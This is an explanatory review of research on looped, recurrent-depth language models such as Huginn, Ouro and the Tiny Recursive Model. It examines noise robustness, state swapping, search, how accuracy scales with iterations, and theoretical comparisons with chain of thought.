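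Olszowiec and colleagues tested how looped models respond to noise in the loop's starting state. They added the noise only at the last position of the prompt and measured its size relative to the state's. For each of 100 prompts per dataset, many of them attempts to obtain harmful answers, they compared one answer generated without noise with three generated at each noise level.

In Huginn, Parcae and retrofitted OLMo, which all have input injection, noise 50 times the size of the state hardly changed how often the model refused, stayed on topic or produced broken text. The wording did change, with a word overlap with the clean answer of 0.39 to 0.77, compared with 0.53 to 0.78 when the noise was four times the size of the state. Huginn's refusal rate stayed at 7 per cent at the two highest noise levels, but 14 of 90 refusals disappeared and 15 of the 1,260 other answers became refusals.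 Two clean runs from different random starts would probably differ in similar ways, so the difference between two such runs is the right baseline for these figures.

Ouro and LoopUS have no injection, and noise four times the size of the state turned their answers into broken text or fluent text about something else. Olszowiec and colleagues call this prompt amnesia, since the noise wipes out the loop's only copy of the prompt. With noise twice the size of the state, Ouro-1.4B still wrote fluently but refused only 25 per cent of safety requests, down from 73 per cent. Of the 73 answers that stopped being refusals, only 12 complied with the harmful request, and 24 answered a harmless misreading of it. The number of iterations doesn't explain the contrast, because Parcae withstood the noise with 8 iterations and LoopUS failed with 20.

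For Huginn, though, this is hardly a new test, because its loop already starts from Gaussian noise, and adding independent Gaussian noise only gives a longer random vector. The block also normalises its output, so the extra length is gone after one iteration. Olszowiec and colleagues say that this robustness is to be expected from the training method. The result supports path independence from longer starting vectors, but it is little evidence of how the model handles noise added at iteration 10, when the state may contain partial results.

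Geiping and colleagues tried adding noise after every iteration while training small models, as diffusion models do, but dropped the idea because it didn't help. That experiment didn't test how a trained model recovers from noise. To test this, one could add noise to Huginn's state at iteration 10 of 32 and count the iterations until the correct answer returns. If answers to sums with more operations took longer to return, even when Huginn had given them equal probability before the noise, that would suggest that Huginn was restarting a serial calculation from the prompt.

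### Changing states in the middle of the loop

Wang and Reid came close to testing this when they replaced Huginn's embedded prompt partway through a run. Huginn always reached the new prompt's answer, even though it continued from a state computed for the old prompt. But the two prompts differed by only one word, so much of the old state may still have been useful. Wang and Reid tested the steps more directly by swapping intermediate concepts, and Huginn's answer rarely changed to match the swap.

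Experiments on small models show how a serial calculation responds when someone alters it. *Beyond the Training Horizon*, by Liang, Jin and Pan, studied two kinds of looped transformer on problems that give a starting entity and a list of relations, such as "the employer of" followed by "the city of", and ask which entity they lead to. The models had three layers and learned only from final answers, on problems with up to 11 relations.

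One model has input injection, starts from a state of zeros, and runs for as many iterations as the problem has tokens. It stores the current entity at the position of the final marker and applies one relation per iteration. When the researchers replaced the state at the marker with the state from another problem, the model applied the original problem's next relation to the other problem's entity. It did this with high accuracy even at steps beyond the training length.

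They also found that the model moves on to the next relation because the state at each relation's position changes once the model has used that relation. Replacing an unused relation's state with its later, used version made the model skip that relation, and the share of correct steps at the 14th relation fell to 9.4 per cent. Adding back the average difference between unused and used states restored the share to its normal level of 93.8 per cent, while a random change of the same size had no effect.

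So a model with input injection can still behave like the single-slot loop. It receives the prompt at every iteration but doesn't use it to recompute the current entity. Once an entity is wrong, the error usually stays. Liang and colleagues found no sustained recovery in the runs they examined. If a model makes an error with probability h at each step and never repairs it, its chance of completing K steps correctly is (1 − h)ᴷ. With h = 0.05, that is 49 per cent for 14 steps. A path-independent loop removes such errors, but it also loses any progress it can't rebuild.

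Training may explain why Huginn recovers and the small model doesn't. Every run in Huginn's training starts from noise, and the block isn't given the iteration number, so it must be able to start from a state that contains no progress. The small model always started from zeros and never had to recover from a bad state.

The other model has no injection and stores the entities along the sequence, each at the position of the relation that produced it. The researchers took 64 problems with 14 relations and replaced the state at the fifth position with one from a problem that had the same relations but a different starting entity. The model gave the other problem's answer 73 per cent of the time. The swap worked only with a recently computed state. After further iterations, the lens still identified an entity in 97 per cent of cases, but the score for the next entity in the chain fell from 0.65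 to 0.04. A swap in Huginn could fail for the same reason, so after a null result researchers would need to check that the transferred state was still in a form the block could use.

### Search in a Sudoku solver

These experiments concern calculations with one correct next step. Sudoku is a better place to look for search because it can require trying out possibilities. The Tiny Recursive Model, a two-layer network with about 5 million parameters, repeatedly updates two states, one for its current answer and one for other working information. *Less is More* (2025), which introduced the model, decodes both states for one puzzle. The answer state gives a nearly complete solution, and the other gives a grid of digits that isn't a solution. The model solves 87.4 per cent of Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard puzzles, according to *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026).

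*Recursive Reasoning as Attractor Landscape Search* examines the path the model's state takes as it iterates. An attractor is a state, or a repeating set of states, that nearby paths move towards. Some of the model's attractors correspond to the correct solution and others to wrong grids. Paths from different starting states separate in the first few steps and end up at different attractors.

The paper also uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each hidden state as a combination of a few learned features. It finds that the model forms its hypotheses early. The features then settle into nearly periodic patterns that mostly stabilise the hypothesis and do little to improve it. Failed runs get stuck in a poor region of the state space. Adding noise to the initial answer and making several attempts let the model escape, and brought it close to the best published results without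 retraining.

The paper concludes that the model searches an attractor landscape, but its findings describe a search across many runs, with the researchers restarting the model each time. A single run settles early on one candidate grid and stays with it even when it is wrong. To count as search, a single run would have to hold at least two candidate grids in its state or leave one for another, and something in the state would have to rate the candidates and determine which one is kept.

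Several methods add the missing parts of a search from outside the model. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* describes running an ensemble of models and taking the answer of the first to halt, which raises accuracy to 97 per cent. *Boosting Inference with Guided Reasoning* perturbs the states to produce neighbouring paths and uses the model's own stopping component to decide which paths to favour. This raised accuracy from 85.9 to 98.0 per cent. The method is a full search, with candidates and an evaluation, but the designers built it around the model. On a set of mazes, the paper's diagnostics indicated that the stopping component was a poor guide, and validation results confirmed this.

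*Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) reaches a similar view of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, the larger predecessor of the Tiny Recursive Model. It describes the model as "guessing" and raises its accuracy from 54.5 to 96.9 per cent by varying the training data, the input and the trained models to get more and better guesses.

### Has anyone shown search in Huginn?

Huginn seems to have far fewer attractors per prompt than the Sudoku solver. The Sudoku solver's answer depends on its starting state, whereas Huginn usually reaches the same answer from every start, so restarting it yields fewer alternatives. Huginn could still be searching within a run, since a search that always finds the same best candidate would also be path-independent. But the main evidence that the Sudoku solver searches is that different starts lead to different answers, and this is mostly not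 the case in Huginn.

In *MoDr*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that Huginn explores poorly because all its reasoning passes through one recurrent block. They gave the block four branches, each a small set of trainable weights added to the block's frozen weights, and a router that picks one branch for each new token. The table shows the models' average accuracy on six sets of maths problems after training on written step-by-step solutions.

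| Model | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Original Huginn | 62.0 |
| Huginn, fine-tuned with one branch | 66.7 |
| Four branches, chosen at random in training and use | 67.4 |
| MoDr's best single branch | 67.9 |
| MoDr with its router | 69.2 |

Fine-tuning alone accounts for 4.7 of the 7.2 points that MoDr gains over the original. The remaining 2.5 points may have little to do with exploration, because the model runs only one branch for each token and never compares its result with what the others would have produced. The router also tends to choose different branches for different datasets, so specialisation is a simpler explanation. Zhang and colleagues present the limits of a single chain as a hypothesis and support it with accuracy scores, but they don't measure how many possibilities Huginn's hidden states represent.

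The changes in Huginn's top-ranked token don't show a search either, since a model that corrects a single estimate would also change its top token. Olszowiec and colleagues found that, for 3 to 11 per cent of all prompt tokens, an earlier iteration predicted the correct next token but the last iteration did not. A loop that compared candidates well should have kept more of these correct predictions. Some of them were probably correct by chance, though, because a model that changes its prediction several times has several chances to be right.

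To provide evidence that Huginn searches, an experiment would have to alter how it compares candidate answers. For (9 + 8) * 2, an experimenter could look for a part of the state that rates the correct answer, 34, above 25, the result of ignoring the brackets. If Huginn is searching, reversing that rating while leaving both candidates in place should make the next iterations keep 25. Directly raising the score of 25 wouldn't test for search, because any model that outputs its highest-scoring token would then change its answer.

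## Do more iterations make the model reason better?

When Huginn writes out its solutions, it solves none of the 1,319 problems in the GSM8K test set with one iteration and 34.8 per cent with 32. Extra iterations made little difference when Lu and colleagues told it to return only the final answer. The table gives their results.

| Iterations | Solved without written steps (%) | Problems solved |
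|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.11 | 41 |
| 8 | 4.47 | 59 |
| 16 | 4.78 | 63 |
| 32 | 4.93 | 65 |
| 64 | 4.70 | 62 |
| 128 | 4.93 | 65 |
| 256 | 4.62 | 61 |

With 8 or more iterations, the results differ by at most 6 problems, which is less than the sampling error of about 8 problems. Lu and colleagues conclude that extra iterations improve results only marginally, whereas Geiping and colleagues write that latent reasoning improves Huginn's performance dramatically.

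Both sets of measurements can be right, because the loop has to do less at once when Huginn writes out its solution. The loop runs again for every token, and each written result becomes input for the next step. Without written steps, the model has to complete every step before the answer appears. Suppose a written solution has five steps and Huginn gets each one right half the time, independently of the others. It gets all five right only 3 per cent of the time. If more iterations raise its accuracy on each step to 80 per cent, it gets all five right 33 per cent of the time. A moderate improvement in each step could therefore explain most of the rise, even if the loop never carries out two steps in a row.

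Huginn's training also included far more examples of writing out steps than of answering directly. Its pretraining data contained a version of GSM8K and large collections of worked solutions, such as MetaMathQA and OpenMathInstruct. It probably contained few word problems followed by only the answer, so the 5 per cent may understate what the model's loop could learn to do.

### Checking the comparison

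Lu and colleagues compare their results with a score of 24.87/38.13 per cent, which they give as Huginn's performance at 64 iterations when it writes out its steps. The first number comes from strict scoring, which requires the answer in a set format, and the second from flexible scoring, which accepts a number found elsewhere in the reply. Geiping and colleagues report the same two numbers, but at 32 iterations and for plain GSM8K, which they describe as a test without examples in the prompt. Lu and colleagues' own prompt has eight examples that give only the answers.

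Huginn's score at 32 iterations with eight worked examples, 34.80/42.08 per cent, is the closer match. With this comparison, written steps add about 30 percentage points on strict scoring instead of 20. Geiping and colleagues report 38.59/47.23 per cent at 64 iterations for a version of Huginn whose weights are averaged over many checkpoints.

The system messages still differ, and adding a system message raised Huginn's flexible score on plain GSM8K from 28.20 to 38.13 per cent. The exact size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but a difference in wording is unlikely to account for all of it. A cleaner test would use the same eight problems and the same system message in both conditions, apart from the instruction to omit the steps, and run both at every number of iterations.

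The score of zero at one iteration is also a poor baseline for reasoning, because Huginn hardly works at that depth. Even on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test that mostly requires recall, it scores 47.1 per cent with one iteration and 93.5 per cent with 32. Training almost never used a single iteration, so it did little to improve Huginn's predictions at that depth.

### The same model without a loop

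To find out how much the loop contributes, Geiping and colleagues trained a second version of Huginn with the same layers and data, but ran its recurrent block only once. They compared the two models after 180 billion training tokens. When the models wrote out their steps, Huginn solved 9.02 per cent of GSM8K under strict scoring (119 problems) and the single-pass version solved 1.82 per cent (24 problems). Under flexible scoring, the figures were 10.24 and 2.20 per cent.

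This is good evidence that repeating the block helps a model with a fixed number of parameters, but it doesn't show that looping is a better use of computation. Training Huginn took nearly as much computation as training a 32-billion-parameter model, and roughly nine times as much per token as training the twin. With that much computation, the twin could have trained on far more text or had more layers.

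They also describe the advantage as especially pronounced on harder tasks such as ARC-Challenge. But Huginn led its twin by fewer percentage points on ARC-Challenge (29.2 against 27.0) than on SciQ (80.6 against 73.2). Their description fits only if we measure scores from the 25 per cent expected from guessing, because Huginn's margin over guessing on ARC-Challenge was about twice the twin's.

*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) compares looped models with an ordinary model that runs equally many layers, a comparison the twin doesn't provide. The models have up to a billion parameters and were trained on 250 billion tokens. In the table, closed-book questions test remembered facts, while open-book questions come with a text that contains the answer. The reasoning primitives include short chains of assignments, such as a = 1, b = 2, c = a, d = b, where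 the model has to give the value of d.

| Distinct layers | Times run | Perplexity | Closed-book (%) | Open-book (%) | Maths word problems (%) | Reasoning primitives (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1 | 7.40 | 11.2 | 33.9 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| 12 | 2 | 7.90 | 9.3 | 30.8 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 4 | 6 | 8.79 | 6.7 | 26.2 | 24.8 | 56.9 |
| 4 | 1 | 10.12 | 1.8 | 13.8 | 9.7 | 19.4 |

With computation held equal, looping made the models worse at predicting text and recalling facts, which fits their having fewer parameters. It made them better at following assignments, and the 12-layer model was also better at word problems. But small differences on these tests aren't reliable. When Saunshi and colleagues trained ordinary 24-layer models with a penalty that made their layers more alike, scores on reasoning primitives ranged from 42.5 to 57.2 per cent, while perplexity hardly changed.

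Across models with different numbers of loops, they found that accuracy rose roughly as

accuracy = α log D + β,

where D is the number of layers run and α and β are fitted constants. Each doubling of depth therefore adds about the same number of points. But they trained a new model for each number of loops. The formula describes the benefit of training with more iterations, and a model that has finished training need not gain anything from running longer.

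Geiping and colleagues also distinguish recall from reasoning. In their tests, supplying a relevant fact raised Huginn's score on OpenBookQA, a science test, by 11.0 points, from 38.2 to 49.2 per cent. The same help raised the scores of two ordinary models, Pythia-12b and a version of OLMo-7B, by 12.6 and 11.6 points. They take Huginn's gain as a sign that it is better at reasoning than at recall, but the larger gains of the ordinary models weaken that interpretation.

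### Where Huginn's gains level off

The number of useful iterations depends on the task. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, Geiping and colleagues find that Huginn comes close to its best score after 8 iterations. Their main results table seems to contradict this, with 45.1 per cent at 8 iterations and 65.2 per cent at 32. The scores probably differ this much because only the 32-iteration row adjusts for the length of each answer option. OpenBookQA shows a similar jump between 16 and 32 iterations, from 24.0 to 38.8 per cent, while SciQ stays the same. So these rows shouldn't be used to measure how much extra iterations help.

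Huginn's accuracy on ARC-Challenge levels off later when the prompt contains more examples. With no examples, accuracy stops rising at around 8 to 12 iterations, with one example at around 20, and with 25 to 50 examples at around 32. Geiping and colleagues suggest that the model uses the extra iterations to reason about the additional information.

This test compares the scores of given options, so Huginn can't write out any steps, and the extra iterations must improve the prediction itself. The result is therefore better evidence for useful latent computation than the GSM8K results with written solutions, but it doesn't show what the computation is. Huginn might be combining several examples, or it might need more iterations to find the relevant one in a long prompt. Repeating one example 25 times would help to separate these explanations, because the prompt would be just as long but contain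 no information beyond that example.

Geiping and colleagues also tested Huginn on adding several numbers. With 32 iterations, it reliably added two numbers of up to four or five digits but rarely added four or five single digits correctly. Its sums of single digits improved steadily with more iterations, while its sums of two- and three-digit numbers were consistently right only above 16 iterations. They ran 50 trials per setting and accepted a reply if the right sum appeared anywhere in it, so Huginn may have written out some of the steps. The result still suggests a limit on how many operations it can combine, since it handled longer numbers better than longer lists.

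### When more iterations do harm

Some looped models get worse if they run for too many iterations. Olszowiec and colleagues had each model predict the next token of a known text after every iteration. Ouro-1.4B, which was trained with four iterations, was most accurate at the third or fourth. By the sixth, its accuracy had fallen from 60.5 to 58.0 per cent. It also became overconfident, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from 5.7 to 8.7 percentage points. This may be partly because its hidden states keep drifting after the fourth iteration.

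The Thinking versions of Ouro were usually most accurate at the first or second iteration, well within the number used in training. Later iterations spoiled more predictions than they corrected: 9.1 per cent against 7.0 per cent in the 1.4-billion-parameter version, and 6.3 per cent against 3.9 per cent in the larger one.

These figures measure how well a model predicts the wording of a problem, not whether it can solve the problem. The Thinking models' later iterations may have adapted to written reasoning and become worse at predicting questions written by people. To find out whether the extra iterations also harm their reasoning, someone would have to compare whole solutions at different depths.

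On the same measure, Huginn's accuracy rose from 45.4 to 62.0 per cent over 16 iterations. It had made 95 per cent of this gain by iteration 8 to 10 and lost none of it afterwards. Parcae and retrofitted OLMo, whose method comes from *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* (2025), gained 2 to 4 points in the first few iterations and then stayed level. LoopUS went from 24.0 to 42.1 per cent in a single iteration, and the next 18 made no notable difference. Unlike Ouro, Huginn was trained at random depths, which rewards a model for keeping a good prediction once it has one. That probably explains why Huginn's accuracy doesn't fall with more iterations.

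More iterations can raise average accuracy while making some predictions worse. In *Think-at-Hard*, Fu, You and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B-Base into a looped model of Ouro's type and compared its predictions after one and two passes. The second pass corrected 8.7 per cent of all predictions and turned 2.1 per cent from right to wrong, which raised accuracy from 73.1 to 79.7 per cent. They call the new errors latent overthinking.

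Fu and colleagues then calculated what the model would achieve if it took a second pass only where its first prediction was wrong. Next-token accuracy would rise to 81.8 per cent, but this follows from the other figures, since such a rule keeps the second pass's corrections and avoids its losses. The results on whole problems are more informative. On a set of competition maths problems, accuracy was 38.1 per cent with one pass, 40.6 per cent with two, and 47.9 per cent with selective passes. However, they selected the tokens by checking each first prediction against that of Qwen3-8B, a larger model. The selection therefore used knowledge that the small model didn't have, which may explain part of the gain.

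The paper's own model, also called Think-at-Hard, has to make this choice itself, using a small network that predicts from the hidden states whether a token needs another pass. It skips the second pass for 93 per cent of tokens, yet scores an average of 3.8 to 4.4 points higher than models that always take it. The model also lets tokens read from earlier passes and uses adjusted weights in the second, so skipping may not account for the whole improvement.

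### What a loop could compute

Saunshi and colleagues prove that a looped transformer can simulate T steps of chain of thought with T loops, so Huginn's poor results without written steps don't come from a general limit on looped transformers. Writing out reasoning is also a kind of loop, since the model runs once for each token it adds. A looped transformer can update the states at all positions in every iteration, so it can also work on several intermediate results at once.

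Suppose the task is to add 7, 5, 8, 6, 9, 4, 3 and 2. A model that writes a running total needs seven additions, one after another, and gets 12, 20, 26, 35, 39, 42 and 44. A loop can add neighbouring pairs at the same time:

- After one iteration, it has 12, 14, 13 and 5.
- After two iterations, it has 26 and 18.
- After three iterations, it has 44.

Each iteration halves the list, so 1,024 numbers would take 10 iterations. Saunshi and colleagues similarly prove that a single transformer layer can combine n elements under a group operation, such as addition modulo a fixed number, in a number of loops proportional to log n. A researcher looking for the running totals in such a model would never find 20, 35, 39 or 42, even though the model computes the sum in stages.

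The saving depends on whether the model can regroup the work. In (9 + 8) * 2, it can't multiply until it has the 17, unless it uses another method, such as 9 * 2 + 8 * 2. Written steps also give the model more working memory, because each token adds a position that attention can read from. Sampling those tokens at random lets the model try a different approach on another attempt. *To CoT or To Loop?* (2025) and *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) formally compare the two kinds of computation.

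A proof of this kind shows that suitable weights exist, but next-token training may never produce them. Huginn doesn't seem to be limited by its number of iterations. If each iteration simulates one written token, 128 iterations would be enough for a 100-token solution, yet Huginn solved no more problems with 128 or 256 iterations than with 32. By iteration 32, most of its states have settled, so further iterations change almost nothing.

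### What training can produce

Small models learn to calculate in several steps inside a loop when their training requires it. Saunshi and colleagues trained models to add up to 32 three-digit numbers, giving them only the problems and the final sums. With 32 numbers, a model that ran its one layer once got almost none of the sums right. A model that ran its one layer 12 times got 99.6 per cent right, almost as many as a model with 12 separate layers.

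They also made a symbolic version of school maths problems, in which each quantity depends on others and all arithmetic is modulo 7, so guessing would be right about 14 per cent of the time. They again trained a separate model for each number of passes. A one-layer model scored 24.5 per cent with one pass, 52.3 with two, 69.9 with four and 73.2 with eight. An ordinary eight-layer model also scored 73.2 per cent. None of these models wrote out any steps, so looping can replace written reasoning on a narrow task if the model trains on that task directly.

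Shapiro obtained a similar result from a pretrained model, the 500-million-parameter Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, though training supervised the intermediate steps at first. Training 6 million added parameters with the original weights frozen gave 83.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 84.0 per cent for training 180 million parameters in the full block. The smaller set did better on problems of up to 11 steps and worse on longer ones. A pretrained network may therefore need few new parameters to carry out steps in a loop, at least on the task it is fine-tuned for.

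Shapiro's model also keeps stepping when it runs for more iterations than a problem needs. If the task is to follow four arrows, a fifth iteration follows a fifth arrow and makes the answer wrong. For a model that takes one step per iteration, accuracy should peak when the number of iterations matches the length of the problem, unless the model has learned to stop. Huginn's flat results up to 256 iterations instead fit a loop that has settled on its answer.

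Geiping and colleagues suggest training looped models to move reasoning from written solutions into the loop. One could do this with Huginn by gradually removing written steps from its training examples. If Huginn could then solve longer problems without writing anything down, but only with more iterations, its present weakness would come mainly from its training rather than its architecture.
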